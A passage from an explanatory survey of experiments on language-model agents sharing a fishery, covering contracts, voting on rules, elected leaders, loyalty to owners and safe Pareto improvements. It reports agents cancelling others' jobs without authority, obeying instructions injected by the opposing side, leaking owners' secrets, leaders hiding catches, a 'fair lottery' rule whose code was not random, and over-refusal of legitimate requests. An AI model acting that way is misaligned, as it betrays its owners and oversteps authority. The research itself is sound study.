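A contract in code lists the squares on which one player pays for the other, and the game makes each payment automatically. A player that can't pay loses all its points. A natural-language contract is the negotiators' conversation, and another language model judges whether each move falls under it. A points contract splits the points for reaching the goal. Six models each played copies of themselves on 80 boards.

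| Contract | Joint reward (1 = best possible) | Games in which both reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% |
| Code, square by square | 0.89 | 79% |
| Natural language | 0.75 | 57% |
| Points | 0.78 | 62% |

Contracts in code had the largest advantage when players had to trust a partner to deliver later. In another version of the game, players exchanged chips on the spot, which left less for a contract to add, and contracts in code raised joint reward only from 0.81 to 0.84. Restraint in a fishery is closer to the version with delayed delivery.

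Natural-language contracts did badly even though they covered about as many squares as contracts in code. On boards where both players needed help, players with natural-language contracts finished together in 46 per cent of games, compared with 61 per cent without a contract and 79 per cent with code. Most contracts didn't quite cover the whole route, so the players still had to trade. Agents with a natural-language contract proposed less than half as many further deals. When they declined to trade, they cited the contract in their reasoning 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for agents with code.

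The judge doesn't appear to have caused the trouble, since it wrongly approved only 3 of 1,155 moves. The agents seem to have treated a vague agreement as complete. Fishers might make a similar mistake if they agreed to "fish responsibly" and stopped discussing what to do when the stock fell. Code is also risky because it covers only the situations its writers foresaw.

Contracts mostly helped the weaker side. On half of the boards, only one player could reach the goal alone. Contracts written as code raised the weaker player's average reward on these boards by 68 per cent but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Both players did better than they could have without dealing with each other on only 6 per cent of these boards. The owner of the stronger agent would therefore have little reason to insist on such a contract.

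Points contracts had the opposite fault, as they were often lopsided. On 39 per cent of the unequal boards, and 74 per cent for the two Qwen models, only one player received any points from the other. Squares are awkward to bargain over, and the agents often settled for an equal number each. A single sum of points makes it easier for the stronger player to demand more. When the stronger player issued an ultimatum, it ended up 7.4 points ahead on average. A fishery contract written in money could be as flexible as one written in points, and as easy to make lopsided.

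Openness can increase the stronger party's advantage. In tests with GPT-4.1, the stronger player negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when both sides could see each other's position and chips, and 5.1 when neither could. It could demand more once it knew how badly the other side needed a deal. Enforcing a catch limit requires everyone's catches to be visible, but a small fishing company would be wise to keep its debts private while it negotiates the limit.

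CT-Bench has two players and no renewable stock, and neither it nor *CoopEval* charges the agents for monitoring or enforcement. For the lake, we can work out how much monitoring would be worth. Without an agreement, five fishers who expect one another to grab get 20 tons each and nothing afterwards. With b at 0.7, a contract that secures 10 tons a month is worth 33.3 tons to each fisher. The gain of 13.3 tons is equivalent to 4 tons a month, so the contract is worth having if monitoring takes less than 4 tons a month from each fisher.

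The group's limit is 20 tons a month, however many fishers share the lake. If an inspector must check every boat, a hundred fishers could spend at most the value of 0.2 tons of fish a month on checking each one. Checking fewer boats would save money, but the fines and deposits would then have to rise. The agents in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* can vote for penalties on excessive catches, but the simulation reports every catch to them for free.

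## Can the agents write and enforce their own rules?

A contract signed in advance can't cover everything that may happen to a lake, so the lake's users may need to change the rules as the stock changes. Ostrom found that people can often do this for themselves. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a summary based on her 1990 book, lists eight features of arrangements that lasted. They have clear boundaries, and their limits suit local conditions and reflect what each user puts in. Users have a say in the rules, monitors are accountable, and penalties start small. Users also have an inexpensive way to settle disputes, and outside authorities respect their right to organise. Large systems divide the work among several layers of organisation.

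Researchers have tried several of these features on groups of language models, though none of the experiments below combines them all.

### A say in the rules

In September 2026, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* introduced GovSim-SelfGovern, which lets the five agents fishing the lake pass their own rules. After each harvest the agents discuss the lake, and each may propose a rule written as a short program. The simulation tests the program on a copy of the lake and reports any errors, which the proposer has two chances to fix. The agents then vote after seeing a one-sentence summary of the rule and a list of its immediate effects. A rule that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round unless the agents repeal it.

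A rule can limit an agent's catch and confiscate some or all of any excess. It can also move resources between the agents' accounts and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the fishery.

In the study, each agent needs 7 tons a round and starves, dropping out for good, if its catch and savings fall short. A run counts as successful if it lasts twelve rounds and no agent starves, even if the agents have voted one out. Eight models each played five runs per condition.

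| Lake's capacity | Sustainable yield | Five agents need | Successes without rules | Successes with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tons throughout | 50 | 35 | 21 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

If the agents save their larger catches from the early rounds, these can just make up for the later shortfall in the middle case, but not in the last case.

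Self-government seems to help when there is enough for everybody, but the evidence is weaker than the first row suggests. After correcting for the study's six comparisons, a difference that large has a 21 per cent probability of arising by chance. The effect also varied by model, with Claude Haiku 4.5 rising from no successes to four out of five and Mistral Small 4 falling from three to one.

Mistral Large 3 failed in an unusual way. Without rules, groups of its agents never took more than the sustainable yield from the 100-ton lake, and the lake survived every time. But on average more than three of the five agents starved, so an owner would gain nothing from this restraint.

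### Voting down the rescue

A lake that holds 56 tons can feed four agents indefinitely. If five agents each take 7 tons per round, a full lake drops to 42 tons after one round and 14 after two. The lake can then sustain three agents at 42 tons, but only one at 14. If the agents have no savings, a group of five that needed to remove one member at the start must remove two if it waits one round and four if it waits two.

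At this level of scarcity, the agents proposed 118 rules whose preview listed at least one agent for immediate removal, and passed two of them. Of the 118, 91 would have removed at least two agents at once, and only one of those passed. Agents who would have been removed voted yes 6 per cent of the time, and those who would have stayed voted yes only 18 per cent of the time. By comparison, the agents passed 35 per cent of proposed catch limits across all three lakes.

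The exception was a rule written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. It removed four of the five agents, including its author, and passed by three votes to two. That run lasted twelve rounds with no starvation. The program included a description of a fair lottery, but its code chose members by how long they had been active.

Agents were much more willing to vote for a removal rule when it wouldn't remove anyone immediately. The study took one rule from an earlier run and changed when it would take effect. Only 8 per cent of votes favoured the rule when the preview showed a named agent leaving at once, compared with 55 per cent when the removal would come later and the preview named nobody. Most voters who saw the second version mentioned the removal when they explained their vote, so they hadn't overlooked it. A group might therefore do better to agree on its rules for a shortage while the lake is full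 and nobody knows who will be removed.

In a separate test, a note that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning reduced support for removing another agent by 28 percentage points, compared with 10 points for a note that the removed agent would die.

The study then tried three changes on the smallest lake. Extended reasoning raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 11 out of 40, but the agents removed somebody in all 11. Letting one agent enact rules without a vote produced 6 successes. A treasury that started with 100 tons produced 11 successes, and ten of those groups kept all five members. With a full lake the group is short by 7 tons a round, or 84 over the run, so the treasury could have saved everyone in every run. But the agents had to keep the lake full and pass a rule to share out the reserve, and in most runs they didn't manage both.

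Rival companies would probably prefer the reserve too. Few owners would accept being excluded from a fishery for the good of the rest, but some might agree to fish less if they were paid to.

### Paying to punish

GovSim-SelfGovern enforces every rule at no charge to the agents, but in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), agents had to spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Before each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Each agent then received 20 tokens and could put any of them into a common fund, which multiplied them by 1.6 and shared them equally among the group's members. Members of the group with sanctions had another 20 tokens that they could keep or spend on one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment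 took three away.

If all seven agents join the same group, each token put in the fund returns about 0.23 to the agent that gave it. An agent that keeps all 20 of its tokens therefore gains 15.4 compared with contributing them. If each of the other six spends one token to punish it, it loses 18, more than it gained by free-riding. Rewards large enough to deter free-riding would have to go to every contributor in every round, while a believable threat of punishment costs nothing as long as everybody contributes.

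| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Joined the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The four models that answered without extended reasoning contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning models contributed 5.4 to 12.6. Contributions from o1-mini eventually fell to zero, and its explanations often included the explicit reasoning that giving nothing would earn it the most. At low and medium effort, o3-mini settled on about 10 tokens whatever the others did. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and two of the reasoning results come from a single run.

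All the models used rewards more than punishments, whereas people did the opposite. The agents couldn't build up penalties against a repeat offender, because their identities changed every round.

Reasoning helped in GovSim-SelfGovern but hurt in the common fund, perhaps because the two differ in who bears the burden of enforcement. Even a selfish agent can have reason to vote for a law that binds everyone if no agent has to give anything up to enforce it. In the common fund, an agent that works out its own payoff will find that it does best when the others contribute and also do the punishing.

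### Choosing a leader

A leader can take over some of the work of writing and enforcing rules. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), eight agents shared a lake holding 100 tons of fish for six rounds. The remaining fish multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3 each round. Four agents, with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive, ran for leader. Each published a plan, and the other four agents voted. The winner's plan guided the group, but every agent still chose its own catch in private. Only the leader then saw what each agent had taken, and it reported this to the others.

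Across three models, groups that elected leaders harvested 55 per cent more than groups without leaders and lasted more than twice as long. The GPT-4o results, from runs in which agents were told to be truthful, show where the benefit came from.

| Leader | Runs that lasted six rounds | Average rounds | Total catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.9 | 118 |
| Elected each round | 63% | 4.5 | 179 |
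| Permanent, cares about the group | 90% | 5.8 | 221 |
| Permanent, competitive | 0% | 1.1 | 101 |

Groups with a good permanent leader did better than groups that held elections, so the main advantage of elections was protecting groups from a bad leader. Voters usually chose candidates who wanted to preserve the lake, and competitive candidates often received no votes. Some of the improvement over leaderless groups may have come from the candidates' restraint, since half the group had been given new personalities. But one good leader among seven ordinary agents was enough to preserve the lake in nine runs out of ten, so the leader's announced plan probably mattered as well.

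Losing an election didn't stop a candidate from overfishing. When each of the four candidates had a different personality, the competitive one took an average of 11.5 tons a round, though an equal share of the sustainable yield was about 6 tons. Catches were also less equal under elections than under a permanent leader who cared about the group.

Monitoring was the weak point. When the instructions allowed agents to deceive one another, GPT-4o groups with mostly self-interested candidates survived in one run out of ten, compared with five when all agents were told to be truthful. Groups with mostly public-spirited candidates did equally well under both instructions. Ostrom's monitors are accountable to the resource's users, but here the monitor was a leader that had its own catches to hide.

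Faulkner and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation, Port of Mars, in which selfish leaders were better at keeping a colony alive. Its researchers suggested that these leaders were better at making others contribute to the colony's upkeep.

### Leaders who compete for members

A leader can also profit at its members' expense. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, October 2026) examines whether the threat of losing members is enough to prevent this. In the paper's game, each group splits a fixed cost of 1 per round equally, so each agent in a group of m pays 1/m. Giving up control to the leader costs a member another 0.6 per round, so joining is worthwhile only in a group of at least three.

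The leader can take 0.4 per round from any member. The victim is locked in for five rounds and then leaves, after which the leader's share of the cost rises by

1/(m − 1) − 1/m = 1/(m(m − 1)).

With a discount factor of 0.99, exploiting one member for five rounds is worth 1.96 to the leader. Losing that member for good reduces the leader's payoff by 2.26 in a group of seven but only 1.70 in a group of eight. Leaders therefore have a reason not to exploit members only in groups of up to seven, so thirty agents would need at least five leaders. Political scientists call an arrangement with several independent centres of authority polycentric, and Ostrom argued for it as an alternative to both central control and pure markets.

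Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations with thirty copies of GPT-6 Luna. At least two groups of three to seven members coexisted in 117 of the 200 periods, but they didn't last. Groups grew to as many as 14 members, leaders exploited them, and then members left and new groups formed. When the agents started out independent, leaders kept 92 per cent of the savings from sharing costs. When all thirty started under one leader, leaders took 104 per cent of the savings, leaving members worse off than they would have been alone.

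The calculation assumes that a lost member is never replaced, but leaders in the simulations could recruit others or win old members back. A larger model, GPT-6 Sol, took this into account more often. Given the same decisions, it began to exploit additional members in 42 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for Luna. Where only Sol did so, most of its explanations cited new or returning members who would replace those lost.

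This game has no shared stock that can run out. Leaving would probably be a weaker threat in a fishery, because a fisher who quits a badly run group still shares the lake with its members.

### A limit that becomes a target

A rule can also change what agents ask for simply by containing a number. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, August 2026) described an experiment called Resource Commons, in which four agents divided 100 units of computing power. Each knew what all four needed and made one request. If the requests added up to more than 100, the agents received shares in proportion to their requests.

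In two versions, the system cut any request above 30 to 30, but only one version told the agents the limit. Among self-interested agents that needed less than 30, none of 256 asked for exactly 30 when the limit was hidden, and 7 did when they could see it. Among agents told to maximise everyone's total welfare, the count rose from 2 to 16. A short instruction to request only what the task needed brought both counts to zero.

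The effect was small, but it shows why a limit should match what users need. The sentence that saved the lake in GovSim named each fisher's sustainable share, so agents that moved towards it were fishing more sustainably. With a general ceiling of 30, an agent that needs 15 may ask for twice as much. People respond to suggested amounts too. *From self-interest to collective action* (Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues, 2025) found that a high default raised how much people took from a shared resource and a low one reduced it, though both effects faded.

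Telling agents to maximise total welfare reduced efficiency more than the visible limit did. With no cap, GPT-4.1 Mini agents used the computing power almost perfectly when told to serve only their own principals, with an efficiency of 0.997. When they were told to maximise total welfare, efficiency fell to 0.825. Some of them reasoned that they should request enough for the whole system, even though a request could only supply the agent that made it.

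Suppose the four need 10, 20, 30 and 40 units. If each asks for what it needs, everyone is satisfied. If the first instead asks for 100 on behalf of the group, the requests total 190, and it receives about 53 units, of which it can use only 10. The other three each get just over half of what they need.

The agents had the right aim but misunderstood the effect of their requests. A hidden cap raised efficiency to 0.958, and a congestion charge raised it to 0.968. Abdullah X found the welfare result only after the main analysis, in one model and a single-round game, so it may not hold more widely.

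### An allocator outside the group

The users could also leave the rules to a system with no stake in the resource. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained such a system to manage a pool of up to 200 units for groups of four people. In each round the system chose how much to give each player, and the player decided how much of it to return. Returned units grew by 40 per cent, so if the system handed out all 200, the players had to return about 143 to refill the pool.

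Two simple rules did badly. Equal shares let players keep their whole share while others refilled the pool, and only 5 per cent of those games reached round 40 with all four players active. The other rule gave players shares in proportion to what they had just returned, so a player who returned nothing received nothing, had nothing to return and was out for good. No group under this rule still had all four players at the end.

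Koster and colleagues trained their allocator by trial and error on simulated players that imitated real ones. With new groups of people, it produced about 150 per cent more income than the proportional rule and divided it more equally. When people kept too much, it usually withheld payments from them for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer. It shared more equally when the pool was full and favoured reliable contributors when the pool was low. The communities Ostrom studied likewise preferred limited penalties to permanent ones.

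The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that mixes the two failed ones. With R units in the pool, equal sharing has a weight of

(R/200)²²,

and proportional sharing has the rest. Equal sharing counts for everything when the pool is full but only about 10 per cent when it holds 180. A retrained version of the allocator earned slightly more than this rule, but the rule spread the money more evenly and people preferred it. They may have liked it partly because the instructions explained how it worked, while for the allocator they gave only its goal.

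An allocator like this has an easier job than a fishery manager, because nobody can take more than it hands out. The owners would still have to agree on its aim. Koster and colleagues chose the group's total income, but an owner who expected a small share might reject that.

### Who pays, and who is bound

If an agent must give something up to enforce the rules, its owner would rather leave enforcement to someone else's agent, as with the envious agents in the orchard. Funding enforcement with a levy on every catch would be fairer, but the agents would have to vote for it, and agents in GovSim-SelfGovern passed fewer than a quarter of proposals to move resources between members. A leader could enforce the rules for a fee, but it might take more than the fee.

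None of the agents that voted had a principal, so the experiments can't show whether a principal would honour the result. A program that controls access to the resource can hold an agent to a catch limit even if its principal objects. But the limit will do little to restrain a principal who can open a second account or send another agent. The boundaries that Ostrom describes would therefore have to specify which principals may use the resource, as well as which agents.

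An agent may not have the authority to accept a fine or a permanent loss of access for its owner. A vote among the agents can't give it that authority, because a majority rule also binds those who voted against it. Each owner would have to agree to the voting procedure when it joins and say which decisions its agent may make.

An owner could reasonably let its agent vote on next month's catch limit, but would be wise to read for itself any rule that could later end its access. In a separate voting test, agents on the smallest lake approved their own removal 34 per cent of the time. Adding a sentence about duty to the community to their instructions raised this to 91 per cent, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent. The researchers didn't test whether a rival could do the same by arguing. In the full simulation, agents voted on summaries of rules without seeing the code,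 and as a result one group adopted a lottery that wasn't random.

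## Can an agent cooperate and stay loyal to the party it serves?

An agent must reach an agreement with its rivals without giving up the interests its owner sent it to protect. Even if the shared resource is still plentiful afterward, that doesn't show whether the agent did both.

Two hypothetical companies, A and B, share the lake, and both have a discount factor of 0.7. Without an agreement, each takes all the fish it can, and B's faster boats get two-thirds of them. B values its 67 tons as much as 20 tons a month forever, and A values its 33 tons as much as 10 tons a month forever. These monthly amounts are the companies' disagreement points. With an agreement, they could divide the sustainable yield of 50 tons a month, 20 tons more than their disagreement points combined.

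The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers choose the division that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. If A gets x tons and B gets 50 − x, the product is

(x − 10)(30 − x),

which is largest when x is 20. A then gets 20 tons and B gets 30, so each gains 10. An equal split also leaves both better off than no deal, although A gains 15 tons from it and B only 5. In fact both companies gain from any division that gives B more than 20 tons and less than 40. But an agent that accepts 18 tons for B has betrayed it, because B would have done better if the talks had failed. The lake is as healthy under that deal as under the others, since the boats still take 50 tons a month.

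### Five tests that an owner can check

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, turns five duties from American agency law, which governs people who act for others, into checks that a program can run on a negotiation's record. The duties are loyalty, obedience to the agent's actual authority, confidentiality, candour and diligence. Negotiations over a shared resource also need a check on whether the agent honours what it signed, because the other users plan their catches around its promise. The table applies five tests to company B's agent.

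| Test | What B can check | A breach that leaves the lake full |
|---|---|---|
| B is no worse off than without a deal | Its share is at least 20 tons | The agent accepts 18 |
| The agent stays within its mandate | B approved whatever needed approval | The agent signs for ten years when it had authority for one |
| It keeps confidences | The messages contain nothing B wanted private | The agent tells A that B would settle for 20 |
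| It reports truthfully | Its reports match the offers and catches on record | The agent reports that A refused a 30-ton share which A in fact offered |
| It honours what it signed | B's catch matches the contract | The agent takes 32 tons after signing for 30, and A cuts back to save the lake |

An agent can pass all five tests and still bargain badly, so Liu separately measures the share of the possible gain it secures. If B's baseline is 20 tons and the most it could get is 40, an agent that gets 25 has secured a quarter of the gain, and one that gets 30 has secured half.

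The disagreement point is also only a minimum, and B may set a higher one. If B tells its agent to accept nothing below 24 tons without asking, the agent breaches its mandate by agreeing to 22 on its own, even though B gains from the deal.

### How loyal language models are

Several recent studies test language models on parts of this list. The studies in this part and the next don't involve a shared resource, so they can show whether an agent serves its owner but not what happens to such a resource.

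In Liu's benchmark, a model negotiates for a simulated owner over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand goods. The owner sets a limit, says which offers need approval, and often names a fact the agent mustn't mention. In 30 per cent of the scenarios the owner tightens the limit partway through, and in 10 per cent the agent should walk away. The other side follows fixed rules. Once the agent reveals its owner's limit, the other side offers exactly that and nothing better.

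To measure the effect of such a slip, Liu wrote a simple rule-based agent that secured 70 per cent of the possible gain on average. When it added one sentence stating its limit, it secured none. B would lose 10 tons a month this way if its agent mentioned the figure of 20 and A's agent then refused to go higher. But Liu made the other side deliberately harsh, and today's models often fail to exploit a disclosed limit.

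The 17 open-weight models Liu tested reached the right outcome without a serious breach in 6 to 75 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model. The rule-based agent did so in 92 per cent, but Liu wrote it knowing how the scenarios worked. The models revealed the owner's limit in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations. When the other side slipped an instruction into its message, they obeyed it 5 to 57 per cent of the time. Across all models, 48 per cent of agreements breached at least one duty. Liu ran the models with extended reasoning off or at a low setting, so stronger agents may do better.

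Making an agent more guarded can stop it from helping the party it serves. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes an agent selling a used car for an owner who wants $15,000 but would accept $12,000. She has asked it not to reveal her minimum or her eagerness to sell. The agent can fail her by naming the minimum, giving in to a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $11,500, or remarking that she seems motivated. It might keep the minimum out of the conversation but then put it in an advertisement. It also fails her if it treats her own notes as secret from her and refuses to summarise them.

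Of 13 models, nine did harm in about 20 per cent of cases or fewer. Three did harm in more than half, almost always by refusing legitimate requests. Li and Shi tried a set of loyalty rules in the prompt and two kinds of extra training, but each either reduced leaks and increased refusals or did the reverse. Agents negotiating over a fishery need to distinguish legitimate requests from those they should refuse, so that they report catches to an inspector but keep their owners' debts private.

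Some agents accept deals that lose their owners money. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that left one side with a loss in 19.2 per cent of cases, compared with 0.6 per cent for mid-sized models and zero for the strongest. Liang and Xu recommend that firms using weaker models check automatically that every contract is profitable. B could likewise have a program reject any share below 20 tons.

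They also compared the models with an equilibrium in which both sides bargain as well as they can and update their beliefs after every offer. The models agreed in 98.9 per cent of negotiations but took about three rounds on average, against 1.25 in the equilibrium. Because the experiment discounted later agreements, the delay reduced the greatest possible gain by 21 to 34 per cent. Delay could be worse on the lake, where one month of unrestrained fishing during the talks would leave nothing to divide.

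The split of the gain depended mostly on the discount factor in each agent's instructions, which set how patient the agent was. An owner can choose this number freely, and it needn't match how much the owner actually loses by waiting. In a fishery, the agent may use the same number to decide how much to catch, so a discount factor chosen to win the negotiation could make the agent overfish afterwards.

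An agent's manner also affects its results. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, in which 278 people wrote instructions for agents. The agents then held about 180,000 negotiations with one another over chairs, jobs and rented homes. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals and did better overall, although they earned less per deal. Dominant agents claimed more in each deal but more often failed to reach one.

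This result may not hold for a company that can do well without a deal. In a made-up example, a warm agent reaches agreement 95 per cent of the time and gets B 26 tons when it does, while a dominant agent reaches agreement 70 per cent of the time and gets B 32 tons. If B gets 20 tons when talks fail, it averages 25.7 tons with the warm agent and 28.4 with the dominant one. B would send the dominant agent, and the companies would be six times as likely to empty the lake.

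### Owners who can't tell how they did

Asking owners whether they are happy won't reveal a poor agent. In Project Deal, the marketplace described earlier in which some people's agents ran on a weaker model, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each to spend. In the market whose trades people actually carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without checking with their owners first.

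Opus agents got $2.68 more than Haiku agents when they sold the same item and paid $2.45 less when they bought. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and in a parallel market Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated Opus's deals 4.05 for fairness and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 what Haiku got them. If people couldn't tell the difference, a split at least that favourable to Opus would occur about one time in six.

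A Haiku agent that sold the bike for $38 may have passed all five tests, since the price could have been above its owner's minimum. The owner could discover the loss only by comparing the price with what another agent got in the same position. Anthropic could make that comparison by running four markets side by side, but a company negotiating over a single lake can't.

Instructions to bargain hard did not significantly change prices or the chance of a sale. The careless delegates described earlier would still be a danger, because their effect doesn't depend on tone.

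The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), tested how well agents knew what their owners wanted. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and let an agent trade for them. Each employee also ranked ten books. When the agents' rankings were compared with their owners', 61 per cent of the pairs of books were in the same order, against 50 per cent expected from guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their owners. As in Project Deal, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

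A fishing company's agent could fail in the same way. If B needs 35 tons in March to fill an order and nobody has told the agent, it may loyally secure 30 tons a month and leave B in breach of the order.

### Separate owners and one budget

In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent run a queue of jobs overnight. All the agents drew on one budget of AI usage that was too small for everyone's jobs. Each agent had information about how important its own researcher's jobs were. The score was the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible value.

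| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serving everybody | 64% | 32% |
| One agent each, able to send messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent each, unable to send messages | 7% | 2% |

In the messaging teams, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. Judged only by its use of the budget, an inactive agent would look restrained, but it ran none of its researcher's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents often made the opposite mistake and cancelled or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so the group gained. But the agents had no authority over those jobs, and some researchers' work didn't get done as a result.

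In a related test, four agents had to get software fixes checked and merged before a deadline. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 81 per cent of the best possible value without guidance and about 97 per cent when they all knew the release manager's order of priority. A single agent serving everyone achieved 92 per cent. Rival fishing companies have no release manager, so they would first have to negotiate the priorities.

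Paliskara and colleagues add in a public summary of the work that some agents made unsupported claims about other people. For group orders such as a shared meal, preventing an agent from ordering until it had read its messages fixed more failed orders than running the task again.

The overnight budget isn't replenished, and tokens left over in the morning are wasted. The study therefore shows how separate agents divide a fixed amount, but not whether they would conserve a supply for later use.

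### Changing the instructions so that nobody can lose

Loyal agents may also fail to agree because each is trying to get more for its owner. On the lake, each company's agent can either hold out for a larger share or give way. The table gives A's monthly tons first and B's second.

| | B's agent holds out | B's agent gives way |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent holds out | 10, 20 | 25, 25 |
| A's agent gives way | 15, 35 | 20, 30 |

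If both agents hold out, the talks fail and the companies empty the lake. The companies could prevent this by agreeing, before the agents meet, that A gets 20 tons and B gets 30. But each company may expect the other's agent to give way, in which case A would expect 25 tons and B would expect 35. That adds up to 60 tons from a lake that yields 50, so no division would satisfy both.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposes a way around such disagreements. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' instructions that is certain to leave every principal at least as well off as the old instructions would have, however the agents would have played. In the paper's main example, two countries may go to war over a desert with oil under it. Each tells its representative to make demands as before but to send no army, and to treat a clash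 of demands as if it were a war. The representatives should then make the same demands they would have made under the old instructions, but without the deaths a clash would have caused.

In the lake example, A and B would sign a contract under which A takes 20 tons a month and B takes 30 if both agents hold out. They would also tell their agents to keep treating that outcome as if it gave A only 10 tons and B only 20. If the agents bargain as they would have without the contract, three of the four possible results stay the same, and the fourth, in which both hold out, gives each company 10 more tons a month. Neither company has to predict which result will occur. Each company's instruction must apply only if the other company gives the matching one, since otherwise a company could exploit a rival that had given the instruction alone.

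The agents must follow these instructions exactly. An agent that acted on its owner's real interests instead would see that a breakdown had become harmless. It would then hold out every time, because holding out would bring more tons whatever the other agent did. A would always end up with 20 tons and B with 30. That is worse for A if its agent would otherwise have won 25, so the change would no longer be safe.

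The method also assumes that agents play two games the same way if only the labels differ. GPT-4-turbo's opposite results in GovSim's fishery and pasture suggest that language models may not.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, propose schemes that don't require agents to value any outcome differently from their owners. One scheme brings in an outside party, much like an insurer. If both agents hold out, A and B still take 20 and 30 tons, but each owes the outsider the value of 10 tons a month. This leaves them with the value of 10 and 20 tons, so a breakdown is as bad as before and their agents have the same reason to avoid it. In return, the outsider pays both companies a fee in advance, which they keep whatever happens. An outsider who expected a breakdown one time in four would pay up to the value of 5 tons a month,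 or 2.5 for each company. Only the outsider needs to forecast the chance of a breakdown. Because it would profit from one, the companies should keep it out of the negotiation.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such schemes exist in almost any game in which the players' interests aren't completely opposed. The companies could still argue about which one to adopt. A contract that gave A 28 tons and B 22 after a breakdown would be just as safe as one that gave them 20 and 30, because each gives A more than 10 and B more than 20.

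*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows that the parties may not need to settle this first. It studies players who act through programs that can renegotiate a bad result. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player does best by being willing to renegotiate, and is then guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. If the deals in the table are the only ones possible, A is guaranteed at least 15 tons and B at least 25, which leaves 10 tons in dispute.

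One party can sometimes make a safe improvement alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource that one of them manages. The other robot would always gain by stealing, so the manager checks constantly for theft, which slows both robots down. If the other robot's owner commits it to not stealing, the manager can stop checking and both owners benefit. A fishing company that publicly fitted its boats with a device to cap their catch might likewise save everyone the expense of inspections.

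Rivals still have to trust such commitments. Checking a catch afterwards may be easier than inspecting an agent's private instructions beforehand, and *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) develops safe improvements from commitments that the parties can verify after the event.

### A neutral AI that hears both sides

The methods so far give each company its own agent. A neutral system could instead learn what both companies want and look for a deal they would miss on their own because each is hiding information from the other.

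Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested this on people negotiating the sale of a web address. Half of the pairs kept the deal they made. In the other half, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and the seller separately after they had agreed, then proposed a revised deal that took effect only if both accepted. Pairs adopted the proposal 87 per cent of the time. On a seven-point scale, pairs with the system were 0.74 points more satisfied with their final agreement than pairs without it. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms that people had seldom thought of themselves.

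It is safer for people to be open after they have agreed on a deal. A buyer with an urgent deadline hides it while the price is undecided, because the seller could demand more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can reveal the deadline, negotiate a new deal, and keep the original if the new one is no better.

Suppose A and B have agreed to take 20 and 30 tons of fish a month from the lake. A neutral system might then learn that A's customers want fish in spring and B's want it in autumn. It could propose that A take 30 tons a month in spring and 10 in autumn, while B takes 20 in spring and 40 in autumn. The total catch would stay at 50 tons a month, and each company would have more fish in the season when it can charge more.

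Yang and Nyarko's findings may not apply to rival fishing companies. Participants were told that they weren't competing for bonuses, whereas rival companies would believe they were competing. The participants also negotiated only once, and not over a shared stock. Fishing companies bargain every season, so A would have to worry that what it revealed this year might raise B's demands next year. Critics of the general idea also doubt that a company running such a system can be loyal to both its users and its shareholders.

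### What each method asks of an owner

| Method | What the owner gives up | What it must reveal | Main danger to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or prompts that make the agent care about others | Some of its own gain | Nothing | Rivals exploit the agent |
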